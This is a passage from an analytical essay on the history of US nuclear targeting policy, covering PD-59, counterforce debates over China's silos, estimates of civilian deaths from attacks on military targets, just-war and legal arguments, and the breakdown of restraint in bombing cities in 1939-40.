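The armed services also had reasons to resist. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs had argued that the SIOP was fine and that changing it would weaken it. When Kissinger visited SAC in March 1970 to learn about the plan, SAC's commander reported that certain aspects "were deliberately not gone into". Some of this was officers protecting their control of war planning, but they also had a valid concern that small options would weaken the large attack. Schlesinger's own guidance accepted some loss of effectiveness in exchange for flexibility. Officers also knew that the command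 centers needed to run a limited war might not survive the start of one.

The results disappointed Carter's White House. In March 1977 Brzezinski complained that most of the new options were still "massive in both direct and collateral damage". Pentagon analysts expected the largest attacks in the new plan to kill only about 2 percent fewer Soviet citizens than those in the old one.

Brown recommended keeping the policy anyway. He wrote that no one could be confident that limited options would deter an attack or control a war, but that a president in a serious crisis would certainly want to consider them. That is a reasonable argument for having the plans, as long as they don't make a president more willing to start using nuclear weapons.

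### Carter's PD-59

Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59) on 25 July 1980. The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) includes a nearly complete text. Carter directed planners to aim the first American response mainly at "military and control targets": nuclear forces, military command posts, conventional forces and the factories that supported them. Attacks on the Soviet political leadership and on general industry became separate options, which a president could order at once or hold back for a long time. The United States would also keep its most survivable weapons in reserve. Destroying the Soviet Union's ability to recover after the war, a central aim of NSDM-242, was no longer a priority.

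Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, proposed a new approach to small options. Since no planner could foresee the crisis, he wanted staffs to design strikes during the war, using satellites and other sensors to find targets, hit them and check the results. Officials called this "look-shoot-look". Odom noted that Brown had already tried it in an exercise, "chasing" troops in Eastern Europe and Korea with long-range nuclear weapons. Odom would have liked to abolish the SIOP, but he kept a section on prepared attacks in his draft, partly because he did not want to "shock the SIOP people and SAC."

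The directive rested on a different theory of deterrence from McNamara's. A Pentagon review in 1978 had concluded that Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war, so the directive was meant to convince them that they would lose the forces they needed to win. Research since the Cold War suggests that the review exaggerated their confidence, and that Soviet commanders had little hope of victory. Carter's advisers also disagreed about what deterred Moscow most. At a meeting in April 1979, Brzezinski and the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, agreed that it was the threat to the Soviet population, but Brown disagreed.

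Newspapers revealed PD-59 within weeks. Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, asked who would be left to "turn off the war" if American weapons destroyed the Soviet command centers. His objection was strong because, although PD-59 allowed a president to spare the political leadership for a time, a Soviet leader who had lost contact with his generals could not have ordered a ceasefire. The directive also included an option to launch vulnerable American missiles on warning of an attack, although White House staff thought it "operationally a very dangerous thing".

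Edmund Muskie, who had replaced Vance as secretary of state, learned of the directive from the newspapers, though he would presumably have had to help negotiate an end to a limited war.

The table compares the four policies. The Foster row combines his 1972 panel with the 1973 review.

| | Targets of the first strikes | Held back | Main difference from 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara, 1962 | Soviet nuclear and other military forces | Cities, under threat from a reserve | |
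| Foster, 1972–73 | One selected group of military targets, or fewer | Cities and, usually, national headquarters | Relied on bargaining more than on destroying Soviet weapons |
| Schlesinger and NSDM-242, 1974 | Limited military targets, often in a local war | Cities, leadership and the resources needed for recovery | Added much smaller strikes |
| PD-59, 1980 | Military forces, including moving armies, and their command posts | General industry and political leadership | Tried to deny victory and find new targets during the war |

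### American policy today

Reagan replaced PD-59 in October 1981 with a directive that kept its general direction. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), which defends this approach, traces the basic framework of current American policy to Foster's 1973 review. Government auditors found in 2012 that the process for writing nuclear targeting guidance had hardly changed since 1991.

In June 2013 the Pentagon published an account of President Obama's nuclear guidance, which required "significant counterforce capabilities" and rejected both countervalue targeting and a minimum deterrent. The account also stated that the United States "will not intentionally target civilian populations or civilian objects." The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review repeated this promise but limited it to targeting "in violation of" the law of armed conflict. A November 2024 Pentagon report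 on nuclear employment strategy described guidance for deterring Russia, China and North Korea at the same time.

The promise not to target civilians still allows attacks that planners expect to kill many of them, because a tank factory or a defense ministry can be a lawful target even in the middle of a city. In 1974, Schlesinger had already drawn the same distinction between targeting civilians and killing them in attacks on other targets.

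The modern statement also differs from McNamara's promise, which depended on Soviet restraint, because it applies whatever an enemy does. Taken literally, it gives up the threat to retaliate against cities, which McNamara had used to give the Soviets a reason to spare American ones. But an enemy who knows that American weapons can reach the factories and ministries in his capital may not notice the difference.

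Several parts of the no-cities doctrine have lasted. War plans since 1962 have included options for attacks that spare cities, presidents can remove targets from a larger attack, and the directives of 1974 and 1980 both called for a reserve that could threaten further destruction. The hope of ending a nuclear war before cities are attacked also survived, at least in those directives.

The public offer to spare cities did not return with the limited options. Nixon and Carter issued their directives in secret, so they were a poor way to tell an enemy that the United States would answer restraint with restraint. By 1973 officials also no longer expected strikes on Soviet weapons to save most Americans. McNamara's campaign against separate allied nuclear forces ended too. In June 1974 the NATO allies, including the United States, formally acknowledged that British and French nuclear weapons helped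 to deter an attack.

### China's silos and the dispute over counterforce

New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. Some American strategists had already called for a larger force. In October 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress recommended preparing to put stored warheads back on existing missiles, which the treaty no longer prevents.

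China is the main reason. It has built three fields with silos for at least 300 intercontinental missiles, and in December 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had loaded more than 100 of the silos. If American planners assigned two warheads to each of 300 silos, they would need 600, or nearly 40 percent of the warheads New START allowed. The Air Force made a similar argument to McNamara in the 1960s.

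The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think such attacks have become far more practical. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they estimated that a warhead launched from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an 80 percent chance by 2017. Better guidance explains most of the change. They also argued that satellites, drones and faster data processing were making mobile missiles and submarines easier to find, and that accurate low-yield weapons could destroy some targets with far fewer civilian deaths.

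If each warhead had an 80 percent chance of destroying its silo, two warheads per silo would leave about 12 of China's 300 silos intact, assuming that the warheads succeed or fail independently and that every missile is still in its silo when they arrive. The second assumption is much weaker, because China might fire on warning of an attack. China also has missiles on trucks and submarines. Lieber and Press are persuasive about fixed targets, but a president would care most about how many weapons of every kind would survive, and a few could destroy several American cities. Kaysen faced the same difficulty in 1961, when the Soviet force was much smaller.

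Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter drew the opposite conclusion in a 2023 article in *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that the United States could deter both Russia and China with its existing arsenal if it stopped trying to limit damage by destroying their nuclear forces. It could threaten their conventional forces and war industries instead. The United States would then no longer need to match every new silo, and Chinese leaders would have less reason to launch early in a crisis.

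The weakness of their proposal is that some of those industries are in or near cities. China's silo fields are in sparsely populated deserts, so attacking them would keep the aim points away from large towns, as McNamara wanted. On balance, Glaser and his colleagues still have the better argument, because a promise to spare Chinese cities would do little to calm a government that expected to lose the missiles protecting them.

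*The Lost Logic of Limited Nuclear Options* describes a third approach. If China invaded Taiwan, the United States might first use nuclear weapons against the invasion fleet at sea, then against air bases and shorter-range missiles, without striking the silos or the defense ministry in Beijing. Every weapon assigned to these strikes would be unavailable for a larger attack, which matters more now than it did in 1974, when the United States deployed 7,940 strategic weapons. The plan also requires an American president to use nuclear weapons first. But it would spare both China's cities and its long-range missiles, at least at the start, which no American offer in 1962 had done.

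## How many civilians an attack on military targets would kill

Limited nuclear options made sense only if an attack on military targets would leave most civilians alive. Schlesinger's 1974 report to Congress described a Soviet attack on such targets that "caused relatively few civilian casualties". When senators asked him that March how few he meant, he answered 15,000, 20,000 or 25,000. By July 1975, the Pentagon's estimates for a full attack on American nuclear forces ranged from 3.2 million to 16.3 million deaths.

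### The Pentagon's estimates of 1974 and 1975

Schlesinger never explained where his first numbers came from, according to *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout from Various Hypothetical Nuclear Attacks* (Daugherty, Levi and von Hippel, 1986). Senator Clifford Case of New Jersey asked for the calculations, and Schlesinger presented some in September 1974. Pentagon analysts had assumed that a one-megaton warhead would explode in the air above each of the 1,054 American missile silos. They estimated that this would kill about 800,000 people and that an attack on bomber bases would kill about 500,000 more. Schlesinger compared these figures with the 95 to 100 million Americans he thought would die in an all-out attack.

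Some senators still doubted him and asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions, to check the Pentagon's figures. The OTA convened a panel under Jerome Wiesner, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The panel reported in February 1975 that the figures were "substantially too low for the attacks in question". One of its members, the physicist Sidney Drell, later described the dispute in *Limited Nuclear War*, a 1976 Scientific American article he wrote with Frank von Hippel.

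Much of the disagreement was about shelter. In an article reprinted in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), Drell wrote that the analysts had assumed about 35 percent of Americans would spend 30 days in shelters that blocked at least 98 percent of the radiation, 20 percent would use their basements, and the rest would stay in ordinary houses. The panel doubted that people in cities knew where the shelters were or would find a month's supplies in them. When the analysts halved the assumed protection, estimated deaths rose by more than half.

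The panel also asked what would happen if the warheads exploded on the ground. The Pentagon's new calculations showed that ground bursts could cause four times as many fallout deaths as air bursts. Wind also mattered, with one hypothetical attack causing three times as many casualties in typical March winds as in typical June winds.

The most damaging criticism was that nobody would launch the attack Schlesinger had described. Drell calculated that it would destroy well under half of the silos even if every Soviet missile worked perfectly. An attacker who wanted better results would need larger warheads or more of them, as the Pentagon's revised figures for attacks on the silos alone made clear:

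| Warheads on each silo (one in the air, one on the ground) | Silos destroyed | Deaths, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Two of 550 kilotons | 42% | 5.6 |
| Two of 3 megatons | 80% | 18.3 |

The heavier attack destroys about 400 more silos and kills 12.7 million more people, or roughly 32,000 for each extra silo. It still leaves more than 200 land-based missiles, along with the bombers and submarines. Schlesinger could describe an attack that killed relatively few civilians or one that seriously damaged American forces, but not one that did both.

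The estimates of 3.2 to 16.3 million deaths were for attacks on bomber bases and two submarine bases as well as missile silos. For the lowest figure, the analysts assumed good shelter and one ground burst per silo. For the middle figure of 6.7 million, they assumed poor shelter, but they also made two changes that would lower the toll: they used only air bursts on the silos and left out the barrage meant to catch bombers taking off. Deaths still more than doubled, so in these cases shelter mattered more than the height of the explosions. The highest figure combined very poor shelter with two ground bursts on every silo.

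Much smaller strikes came closer to what Schlesinger had promised. The Pentagon also considered an attack on the five American bases that would fly heavy equipment to a war in Europe. Hitting each base with a 200-kiloton cruise missile would kill about 70,000 people in total, and hitting each with a submarine missile of about 1.2 megatons would kill 210,000. Moving the aim points of the larger warheads slightly would cut their toll to 135,000. Nixon had ordered options of this kind in NSDM-242, so his planners had some reason to think they could avoid killing millions. Even so, the lowest of these tolls is nearly three times the highest figure Schlesinger gave in March 1974.

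### How a ground burst makes fallout

A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium atoms into radioactive fragments. If the explosion is high enough, the fragments form fine dust that drifts down over months or years, after most of the radioactivity has decayed. If the fireball touches the ground, it draws up thousands of tons of soil and rock, which melt or vaporize and mix with the fragments. The cloud from a one-megaton bomb rises about eight miles. The larger particles fall within a day or so, in a long strip downwind.

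Scientific American gave typical dimensions for that strip. If particles take eight hours to settle in a 20-mile-an-hour wind, they land about 160 miles away on average, and the strip is about 25 miles wide at a distance of 100 miles. With two one-megaton ground bursts on each of the 150 silos around Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, the zone lethal to people indoors would reach the border between Illinois and Indiana. In a 60-mile-an-hour wind it would reach Virginia.

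The danger falls quickly at first and then slowly. Drell and von Hippel considered the fallout from one megaton of fission, spread evenly over 1,000 square miles of flat land. Ten hours after the explosion, someone standing outdoors would receive 250 rems an hour (a rem is a unit of radiation dose, and about 450 received within a few days kill half the people exposed). The rate drops about sixteenfold for each tenfold increase in time, so after t hours it is

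250 × (t ÷ 10)^−1.2 rems an hour

Adding up the dose from the tenth hour onward gives a rough idea of how long different kinds of shelter keep people alive:

| Shelter | Share of radiation that gets in | Time to receive 450 rems |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | About 2 hours |
| House, above ground | One-third | About 8 hours |
| Partly underground shelter | One-tenth | About 3.5 days |
| Deep basement | One twenty-fifth | More than 30 days |

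The calculation slightly exaggerates the danger over several days, because the body repairs some of the damage. But it assumes that people never leave their shelters, though they would have to look for food, water or relatives. Daugherty and colleagues calculated that someone who spent two days behind a perfect shield and then went out for two hours a day would be no better protected than someone who stayed in a shelter that let in one-twentieth of the radiation. They therefore rejected claims that improvised shelters could cut the dose more than a hundredfold.

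Attackers have reason to use ground bursts against silos because only a powerful explosion very close by will destroy one. In 1975 the Pentagon thought that a one-megaton air burst at about 1,000 feet could work as well as a ground burst if it was accurate enough. Soviet engineers then built much stronger silos. *Attacking Russia's Nuclear Forces* (2001), a report by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, found that American warheads would be useless against these silos if they exploded much more than 200 meters up. Fuzes probably could not control the height to better than about 200 meters, so a careful planner would choose a ground burst. Stronger silos therefore made an attack on the missiles more dangerous to people living downwind.

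### Later estimates

The Wiesner panel had recommended a broader study, and in 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* collected secret estimates from several government agencies. Daugherty and colleagues then built the first model outside government that could do similar calculations. In 1988 Barbara Levi, Theodore Postol and others extended the work to the Soviet Union in the Scientific American article *Civilian Casualties from Counterforce Attacks*. The table compares their results with the Pentagon's and the NRDC's.

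| Source | Attack | Main assumptions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 1974 | 1,054 US silos, one warhead each | Air bursts, good shelter | 0.8 million |
| Pentagon, 1975 | US silos, bomber bases and two submarine bases | Good to very poor shelter | 3.2–16.3 million |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1979 | US nuclear forces | From excellent shelter to almost none | Under 1% to 11% of the population |
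| Office of Technology Assessment, 1979 | Soviet nuclear forces | Soviet Union strikes first; smaller US warheads | Under 1% to 5% of the population |
| Daugherty and colleagues, 1986 | 1,215 US targets, almost 3,000 warheads | Moderate to poor shelter; includes later cancers | 13–34 million |
| Scientific American, 1988 | The same number of US targets | Similar, without later cancers | 12–27 million |
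| Scientific American, 1988 | 1,740 Soviet targets, over 4,000 warheads | Similar, without later cancers | 15–32 million |
| NRDC, 2001 | Russian nuclear forces, 1,289 warheads | Results vary by month | 8–12 million |

The lowest American estimates from 1979 depend on a better shelter program than the country had. The highest estimate, 11 percent of the population, was about 25 million people.

Daugherty and colleagues nearly reproduced the Pentagon's results when they used its assumptions. For an attack on silos alone, they estimated 4.9 million deaths, compared with the Pentagon's 5.6 million. Their higher totals came from a longer list of targets, later deaths from cancer, and doubts about two standard assumptions, one of which was the lethal dose of radiation. A new analysis of Hiroshima victims put that dose at about 220 rads (roughly 220 rems for this kind of radiation), half the official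 figure.

The other assumption was about how many people fire would kill. The usual government method took the death rate at Hiroshima for each level of blast pressure and applied it to larger bombs. Many people at Hiroshima escaped before separate fires merged, because the burned area was only about two kilometers in radius. A one-megaton bomb might burn everything within 8 to 15 kilometers, too far for most people to walk out in time. Assuming that everyone died except near the edge of the fire, Daugherty and colleagues got 1.5 to 4 times as many deaths from air bursts as the government method did.

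The modeled attack on Soviet or Russian forces shrank by about two-thirds between the 1988 and 2001 studies, from more than 4,000 warheads to 1,289. The low estimate of deaths fell by roughly half, and the high estimate by nearly two-thirds. The studies covered different countries and used different methods, but smaller arsenals probably did reduce the number of deaths.

None of these figures includes people who would starve or die of disease after the attack. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that soot from a full war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to kill more than five billion people through hunger. A 2025 report by the US National Academies, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, stressed that each step in such estimates is uncertain, from the fires to the smoke to the harvests. Most of the soot would come from burning cities. If the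 climate effects are anywhere near as bad as Xia's team calculated, they greatly strengthen the case for sparing cities, because doing so would also protect countries outside the war.

### Bases, ports and command posts

Silos made up more than 90 percent of the targets in the 1986 study, but they accounted for almost none of the deaths from blast and fire. Daugherty and colleagues calculated the deaths, in millions, for an attack on each kind of target separately:

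| US targets | Number | Deaths from blast and fire | Deaths from fallout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos and launch centers | 1,116 | 0.1–0.2 | 2.2–14.9 |
| Bomber and tanker bases | 34 | 4.2–6.7 | 0.5–3.6 |
| Naval bases | 16 | 1.0–3.3 | 0.4–4.5 |
| Command, communication and warning sites | 40 | 1.4–4.0 | 0.1–2.4 |
| Nuclear weapon stores | 9 | 0.3–0.9 | 0.2–2.3 |

The Air Force had put its missiles in thinly populated areas, but tanker aircraft used airports near Chicago, Milwaukee, Phoenix and Salt Lake City. An attacker trying to destroy aircraft in the air would surround each base with explosions. The study assumed one large ground burst and 14 smaller air bursts per base, enough to kill everyone within 13 to 17 kilometers. Many coastal cities grew up beside the deep water that ports need. The Office of Technology Assessment counted more than 200,000 people at risk from the immediate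 effects of an attack on the submarine base near Charleston, South Carolina.

A crisis could bring targets closer to cities. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force made its bombers harder to destroy by scattering them to 40 civilian airports, many near large cities. Daugherty and colleagues left such airports out, so their totals are probably too low for an attack that followed days of tension.

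The Soviet Union also had military targets in or near its cities. Command bunkers ringed Moscow, the Baltic fleet had its headquarters in Leningrad, and missile submarines used Vladivostok. Several missile fields were in the crowded western part of the country, including Kozelsk, southwest of Moscow. The NRDC found that June winds would carry fallout from an attack there straight toward the capital. Under its least favorable assumptions, with nobody sheltering, an attack on that field alone would kill 13.3 million people. Burr notes that people in Moscow could receive up to 1,000 rems, more than twice the usual lethal dose.

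The megatonnage the NRDC assigned to Kozelsk implies about 60 silos, a sixth of Russia's total. Exempting that one field could save millions of lives in some months, but would leave its missiles untouched. According to the Scientific American article, attacks on almost any single class of targets would kill at least a million people, and millions would die even if one or two whole classes were left out.

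### The same bombs on different targets

Most comparisons of counterforce and countervalue attacks don't separate the effect of the choice of targets from the effect of the number and size of the weapons. Daugherty and colleagues did so by estimating the deaths if about 100 one-megaton bombs exploded in the air over each of three sets of American targets. The table gives deaths in millions. The range in the last column depends on how far the fires spread.

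| Targets | Standard blast model | Fire model |
|---|---|---|
| Centers of the 100 largest urban areas | 14 | 23–56 |
| 101 important arms factories | 11 | 17–38 |
| 99 nuclear bases, stores and command sites | 3 | 6–19 |

Attacking nuclear forces instead of city centers would have killed two-thirds to four-fifths fewer people. Attacking factories instead would have killed only a fifth to a third fewer, because most of the factories were in places like Boston, Detroit and Los Angeles. The authors concluded that a Soviet promise not to target cities should give Americans little comfort. That conclusion is fair if the promise still allowed attacks on industry. But a promise to attack only nuclear forces would have been worth a great deal, even though the 3 to 19 million deaths from such an attack would have been the worst disaster in American history.

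The official estimates from 1979 follow the same pattern. On the less optimistic assumptions, an attack on US nuclear forces would kill 7 to 11 percent of Americans who stayed where they were. Adding other military targets raised this to 26 or 27 percent, and adding economic targets raised it to between 59 and 77 percent. Targeting the population as well raised it only to between 60 and 88 percent, so not targeting people made little difference once industry was a target.

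This is a serious problem for Schlesinger's 1974 guidance, which excluded the population as a target but included industry. It is a smaller problem for Carter's directive, which made general industry a separate option. McNamara's narrower list of targets in 1962 would more plausibly have spared people, as long as Soviet planners adopted a similar one.

Nuclear strikes on battlefield targets would also kill many civilians. In *"Limited" Nuclear War in East and West Germany*, Arkin, von Hippel and Levi (1982) found that even the smallest militarily useful nuclear strikes in the two Germanies would kill many millions of people. Their finding supports West German fears about limited war.

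### Smaller and more accurate weapons

All these studies assumed large warheads. Lieber and Press argue that accurate delivery now allows attacks with virtually no fallout, and smaller bombs would also reduce deaths from blast. The area exposed to a given blast pressure grows with the two-thirds power of the yield, so a 0.3-kiloton bomb exposes a hundredth as much area to that pressure as a 300-kiloton bomb. It also produces about a thousandth as much radioactivity, if the same share of its energy comes from fission.

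The strength of the target limits how small a weapon can be. The NRDC calculated that a 300-kiloton ground burst would severely damage the strongest Russian silos within 137 meters. The 0.3-kiloton bomb would have to explode within about 14 meters to do the same damage. Half the warheads of the MX, among the most accurate missiles the United States ever deployed, would have missed by more than 91 meters. A guided bomb might get close enough, but the aircraft carrying it would take hours to arrive, and the missile might have been launched by then. The bomb's fireball would also touch the ground at that distance, so there would still be some fallout.

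Small weapons are much better suited to airfields, bunkers of ordinary strength and mobile launchers whose position is known. They could greatly reduce deaths in a strike on a few such targets, perhaps to the level Schlesinger described in 1974. That reduction is less certain in an attack on hundreds of hardened silos, where planners who want to hit every missile quickly still have good reasons to use large warheads.

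### Military targets inside Moscow

In 1983 the U.S. Catholic bishops published *The Challenge of Peace*, a pastoral letter on nuclear war. The Reagan administration had assured them that it did not target the Soviet civilian population as such, but the bishops noted that American planners had identified 60 military targets within the city of Moscow.

The NRDC expected a 100-kiloton warhead exploding 400 meters up to start mass fires as far as 4.5 kilometers away, covering about 64 square kilometers. Moscow covered roughly 900 square kilometers in the 1980s, so fires from 14 such warheads could have covered an area the size of the city. Even without targeting civilians, an American attack that used one on each of the 60 targets would have left few survivors in Moscow.

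One way to tell whether a planner intends civilian deaths is to ask whether he would still want to bomb the target if the civilians left. If everyone moved out of Moscow, he would still want to bomb the defense ministry. A planner who bombs Leningrad to punish the Soviet government for the loss of Chicago would have much less reason to bomb it if it were empty. The two planners have different purposes, but a bomb on the ministry would still kill a family living beside it.

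### Foreseen deaths and the just-war tradition

The principle of double effect, which Catholic theologians developed over several centuries, explains when someone may do something he knows will cause harm. The act must not be wrong in itself. He must intend only the good result, and the harm must not be his means of achieving it. The good must also be enough to justify the harm, a condition usually called proportionality. Under this principle, a bomber crew may attack a submarine port knowing that some people who live by the docks will die, but may not kill them to frighten the government.

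Paul Ramsey used this distinction to defend a form of nuclear deterrence. He thought attacking cities was always wrong, but attacking military forces was sometimes permissible even if many civilians died. He added that a government would still fear such a war, because it could foresee how many of its people would die in attacks on nearby military targets. In his view, the United States could therefore deter an attack without intending to kill civilians.

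The political philosopher Michael Walzer objected in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that Ramsey was relying on deaths he claimed not to intend. If the deterrent works only because millions of civilians would die, their deaths look like part of the plan. The objection is strong, and the empty-city question strengthens it, since Ramsey's deterrent would be weaker if the Soviet Union moved its people away from its bases. Ramsey could reply that he would welcome such a move and could still threaten the forces themselves, but he would then have to show that this threat was enough to deter.

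Walzer also thought double effect allowed soldiers too much. In his version, they must try to reduce the harm they foresee, even to their own disadvantage, and saying they regret civilian deaths is not enough. A nuclear planner might have to leave out the tanker base at Chicago, or use air bursts that destroy fewer silos.

The bishops objected to counterforce attacks mainly on grounds of proportionality. They judged that strikes on military or industrial targets in populated areas could kill so many civilians that the strikes would be wrong even if nobody intended the deaths. They also opposed any deliberate attack on cities, even in retaliation. They accepted deterrence only on strict conditions, including that governments treat it as a step toward disarmament.

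Albert Wohlstetter, who had raised the question of targeting cities at RAND in 1959, replied in *Commentary* in June 1983. He argued that the bishops and many supporters of assured destruction were wrong to think mass killing was unavoidable. Better accuracy let the West aim at Soviet military power with smaller weapons, and a threat to Soviet forces was easier to believe than a threat to kill civilians. He was right that accuracy could change the moral problem, and later technology has strengthened his case. But his argument is about what precise weapons could do, and a government deserves moral credit only if its war plans actually use small weapons and leave out targets that it cannot hit without killing huge numbers of people.

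Proportionality is hard to apply because it depends on what the missiles would do if they were not destroyed. Suppose a Soviet planner in 1975 is considering the heavier attack on American silos, which kills about 32,000 Americans for each extra silo destroyed. By Pentagon estimates from the 1960s, the first 200 one-megaton warheads to hit Soviet cities would kill roughly 250,000 people each on average. Assume the planner counts every life equally and each missile carries one such warhead. Destroying an extra missile then saves more people than it kills if the chance that it would otherwise hit a city is more than about one in eight.

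A leader could use this reasoning to call 12.7 million extra deaths proportionate. But the reasoning leaves out that his own attack would make retaliation from the surviving missiles and submarines far more likely. A leader who is sure that war has already begun can ignore that effect, but he is also the one most likely to be acting on a false alarm. Collateral deaths also weaken the bargain McNamara offered, since an enemy who has already lost millions of people has less to save by holding back.

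### What the law requires

The modern law of war contains similar rules. It prohibits attacks directed at civilians, and attacks on military targets if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Attackers must also take feasible precautions to reduce the harm, and defenders must keep civilians and military targets apart where they can. The United States has never ratified the 1977 treaty that spells out these rules, but it accepts that the first two, known as distinction and proportionality, apply to its nuclear plans.

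In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. The judges could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defense, when a state's survival was at stake. Governments would probably describe almost any nuclear war in those terms.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, and Allen Weiner, a lawyer, argued in 2021 that existing law limits American planners more than many of them had assumed, and that the United States may not deliberately attack an enemy's civilians even in reprisal for an attack on its own. If they are right, it would be unlawful today to use the reserve force with which McNamara wanted to threaten Soviet cities, at least against the cities themselves. A president could still threaten military and industrial sites inside them, subject to proportionality.

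They also argued that a commander must not use a nuclear weapon if a conventional one would achieve the same result, or a large nuclear weapon if a smaller one would. This rule is easier to apply than proportionality because it compares two ways of hitting the same target and doesn't require deciding how many lives a missile silo is worth. In the Pentagon's example of the five airlift bases, the cruise missiles killed 70,000 people and the larger submarine warheads killed 210,000. If both would close the runways, a commander who chose the larger warheads would break the law even if a court could accept 210,000 deaths as proportionate.

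## Whether restraint would survive the start of a nuclear war

Legal rules and bargains like McNamara's can limit a nuclear war only while someone still controls the weapons. Supporters of limited war think leaders would hold back because they would still have so much to lose. Skeptics think that after the first explosions, leaders would know too little about the war and control too little of it to hold back, even if they wanted to.

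The supporters' argument for restraint applies at every stage of a war. By the Pentagon's 1964 estimates, the first 100 one-megaton warheads to reach Soviet cities would kill 25 million people, and the next 100 would kill another 21 million. A Soviet premier who had already lost 25 million people could still save 21 million by stopping.

In *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, a 1965 RAND memorandum, Brodie looked for evidence in how Soviet leaders had behaved in crises. He thought the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the pressure on the city in 1958 and 1961 showed that they were reluctant to push too hard. But nobody attacked the Soviet Union in those crises, so they are weak evidence of what its leaders would do after losing a city. More recently, the National Institute for Public Policy published a long paper on the reasons an enemy might have for limiting its nuclear strikes, so that American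 threats could reinforce them. It contains repeated warnings that nobody can credibly predict which of those reasons would matter in a real war.

Most skeptics accept that leaders would have good reasons to stop. But they doubt that a leader could tell whether the last explosion had ended an attack or begun one, or that an order to cease fire would reach every submarine.

### The bombing of cities in 1939 and 1940

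The nearest real case is the air war between Britain and Germany, which began with both sides sparing cities.

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt (1939) asked every government that might join the war to promise not to bomb civilians or "unfortified cities" from the air. Like McNamara's later offer, the promise would hold only if the enemy kept to it too. The American ambassador in Paris, Bullitt (1939), reported receiving the French reply that evening. Britain and France welcomed the appeal and said that their commanders already had orders to bombard only strictly military targets. Hitler replied on 3 September that he had already given such an order, but that continuing it depended on "the compliance of our opponents," as quoted in the Gisborne Herald's *Attitude to Roosevelt* (1939).

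German aircraft had already bombed Warsaw six times on the first day of the war, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1943), the record of Parliament. In *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians*, Roosevelt wrote that he was deeply shocked and hoped the governments would renew their orders. In mid-September, Hitler's headquarters announced that German forces would bombard open towns in Poland. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1939) took this as Germany's real answer to Roosevelt.

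Restraint lasted much longer in the west. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, found that for about nine months Britain and Germany kept to an understanding to spare each other's cities, without a treaty. Poland had little ability to retaliate against German cities, whereas Britain had a bomber force built to attack them. The difference supports the view that fear of retaliation can protect cities after a war has begun, though Hitler also hoped to make peace with Britain and had no such plans for Poland.

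The limit then broke down over four months in 1940:

| Date | What happened | The other side's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11–12 May | British bombers hit Mönchengladbach, possibly without permission | None |
| 14 May | German bombers destroyed the center of Rotterdam | The British Cabinet widened its list of permitted targets |
| 15 May | Britain officially began bombing industrial targets in Germany | No immediate retaliation |
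| 24 August | Twelve German bombers missed targets east of London and hit the city, killing four people | Britain sent about 100 bombers to Berlin |
| 7 September | Germany began its mass bombing of London | Britain went on bombing German cities |

*The Road to Total War* (Sallagar 1969), a RAND study of the air war's lessons for a controlled nuclear war, describes the British Cabinet's decision of May 1940 as a loosening of definitions rather than an open decision to bomb civilians. Bomber Command had been limited to military objectives in the narrowest sense. It could now also attack targets "as closely related as possible" to them, which could include a factory or a rail yard in the middle of a town. Crews flying at night often could not find the factory, so they bombed the town they thought it was in. When the Cabinet made the morale of German civilians the main target of the bombing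 in 1942, it was largely approving what crews were already doing.

Hitler ignored the British raids in May, reportedly assuming that someone had panicked during the fighting in France or that the air force had acted on its own. When German crews bombed London by mistake in August, he was furious, and the men were sent to the infantry as punishment. Churchill could have treated that raid as an accident too, since only 12 aircraft took part and the damage was light, but he sent bombers to Berlin the next day.

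### Three explanations for the breakdown

The political scientist George Quester suggested in *Deterrence Before Hiroshima* (1966) that Churchill had a strategic reason to escalate. The German air force was attacking the Royal Air Force's fighter defenses, and if those defenses failed, Britain was lost. Bombing Berlin might provoke Hitler into attacking London instead, which would give the fighters time to recover. Legro objects that this explanation fits what happened next but has little direct evidence. He adds, following Sallagar, that the fighter force was in much better shape on 24 August than two weeks later.

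Legro's explanation is military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the best way to fight. British air officers had taught since the First World War that bombing an enemy's homeland would win wars. Hugh Trenchard, who led the service for most of the 1920s, estimated that the effect on morale was 20 times the physical damage. German air officers expected mainly to support the army. They were busy in France when Britain bombed the Ruhr in May, and had no strong desire to do anything else. Churchill had long doubted that bombing civilians would win a war. But after he became prime minister in May, his air staff pressed him to take the war to Germany, and bombing was the attack Britain was best prepared to make. He was already asking about a raid on Berlin in July, with 1 September as a planning date, so the accident over London was probably not his only reason for attacking Berlin.

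This explains well why the two governments reacted so differently to similar accidents, but it doesn't explain as well why the German air force, despite its culture, attacked London night after night in September.

Sallagar argues that Hitler bombed London in September 1940 because he had threatened to invade Britain, kept postponing the invasion and was beginning to look ridiculous. Destroying London offered him a way out that did not involve crossing the Channel. In Sallagar's view, Hitler would have attacked the city anyway, and the British raids on Berlin gave him an excuse. The British had expected Germany to answer each raid with a similar one, as Britain would have done.

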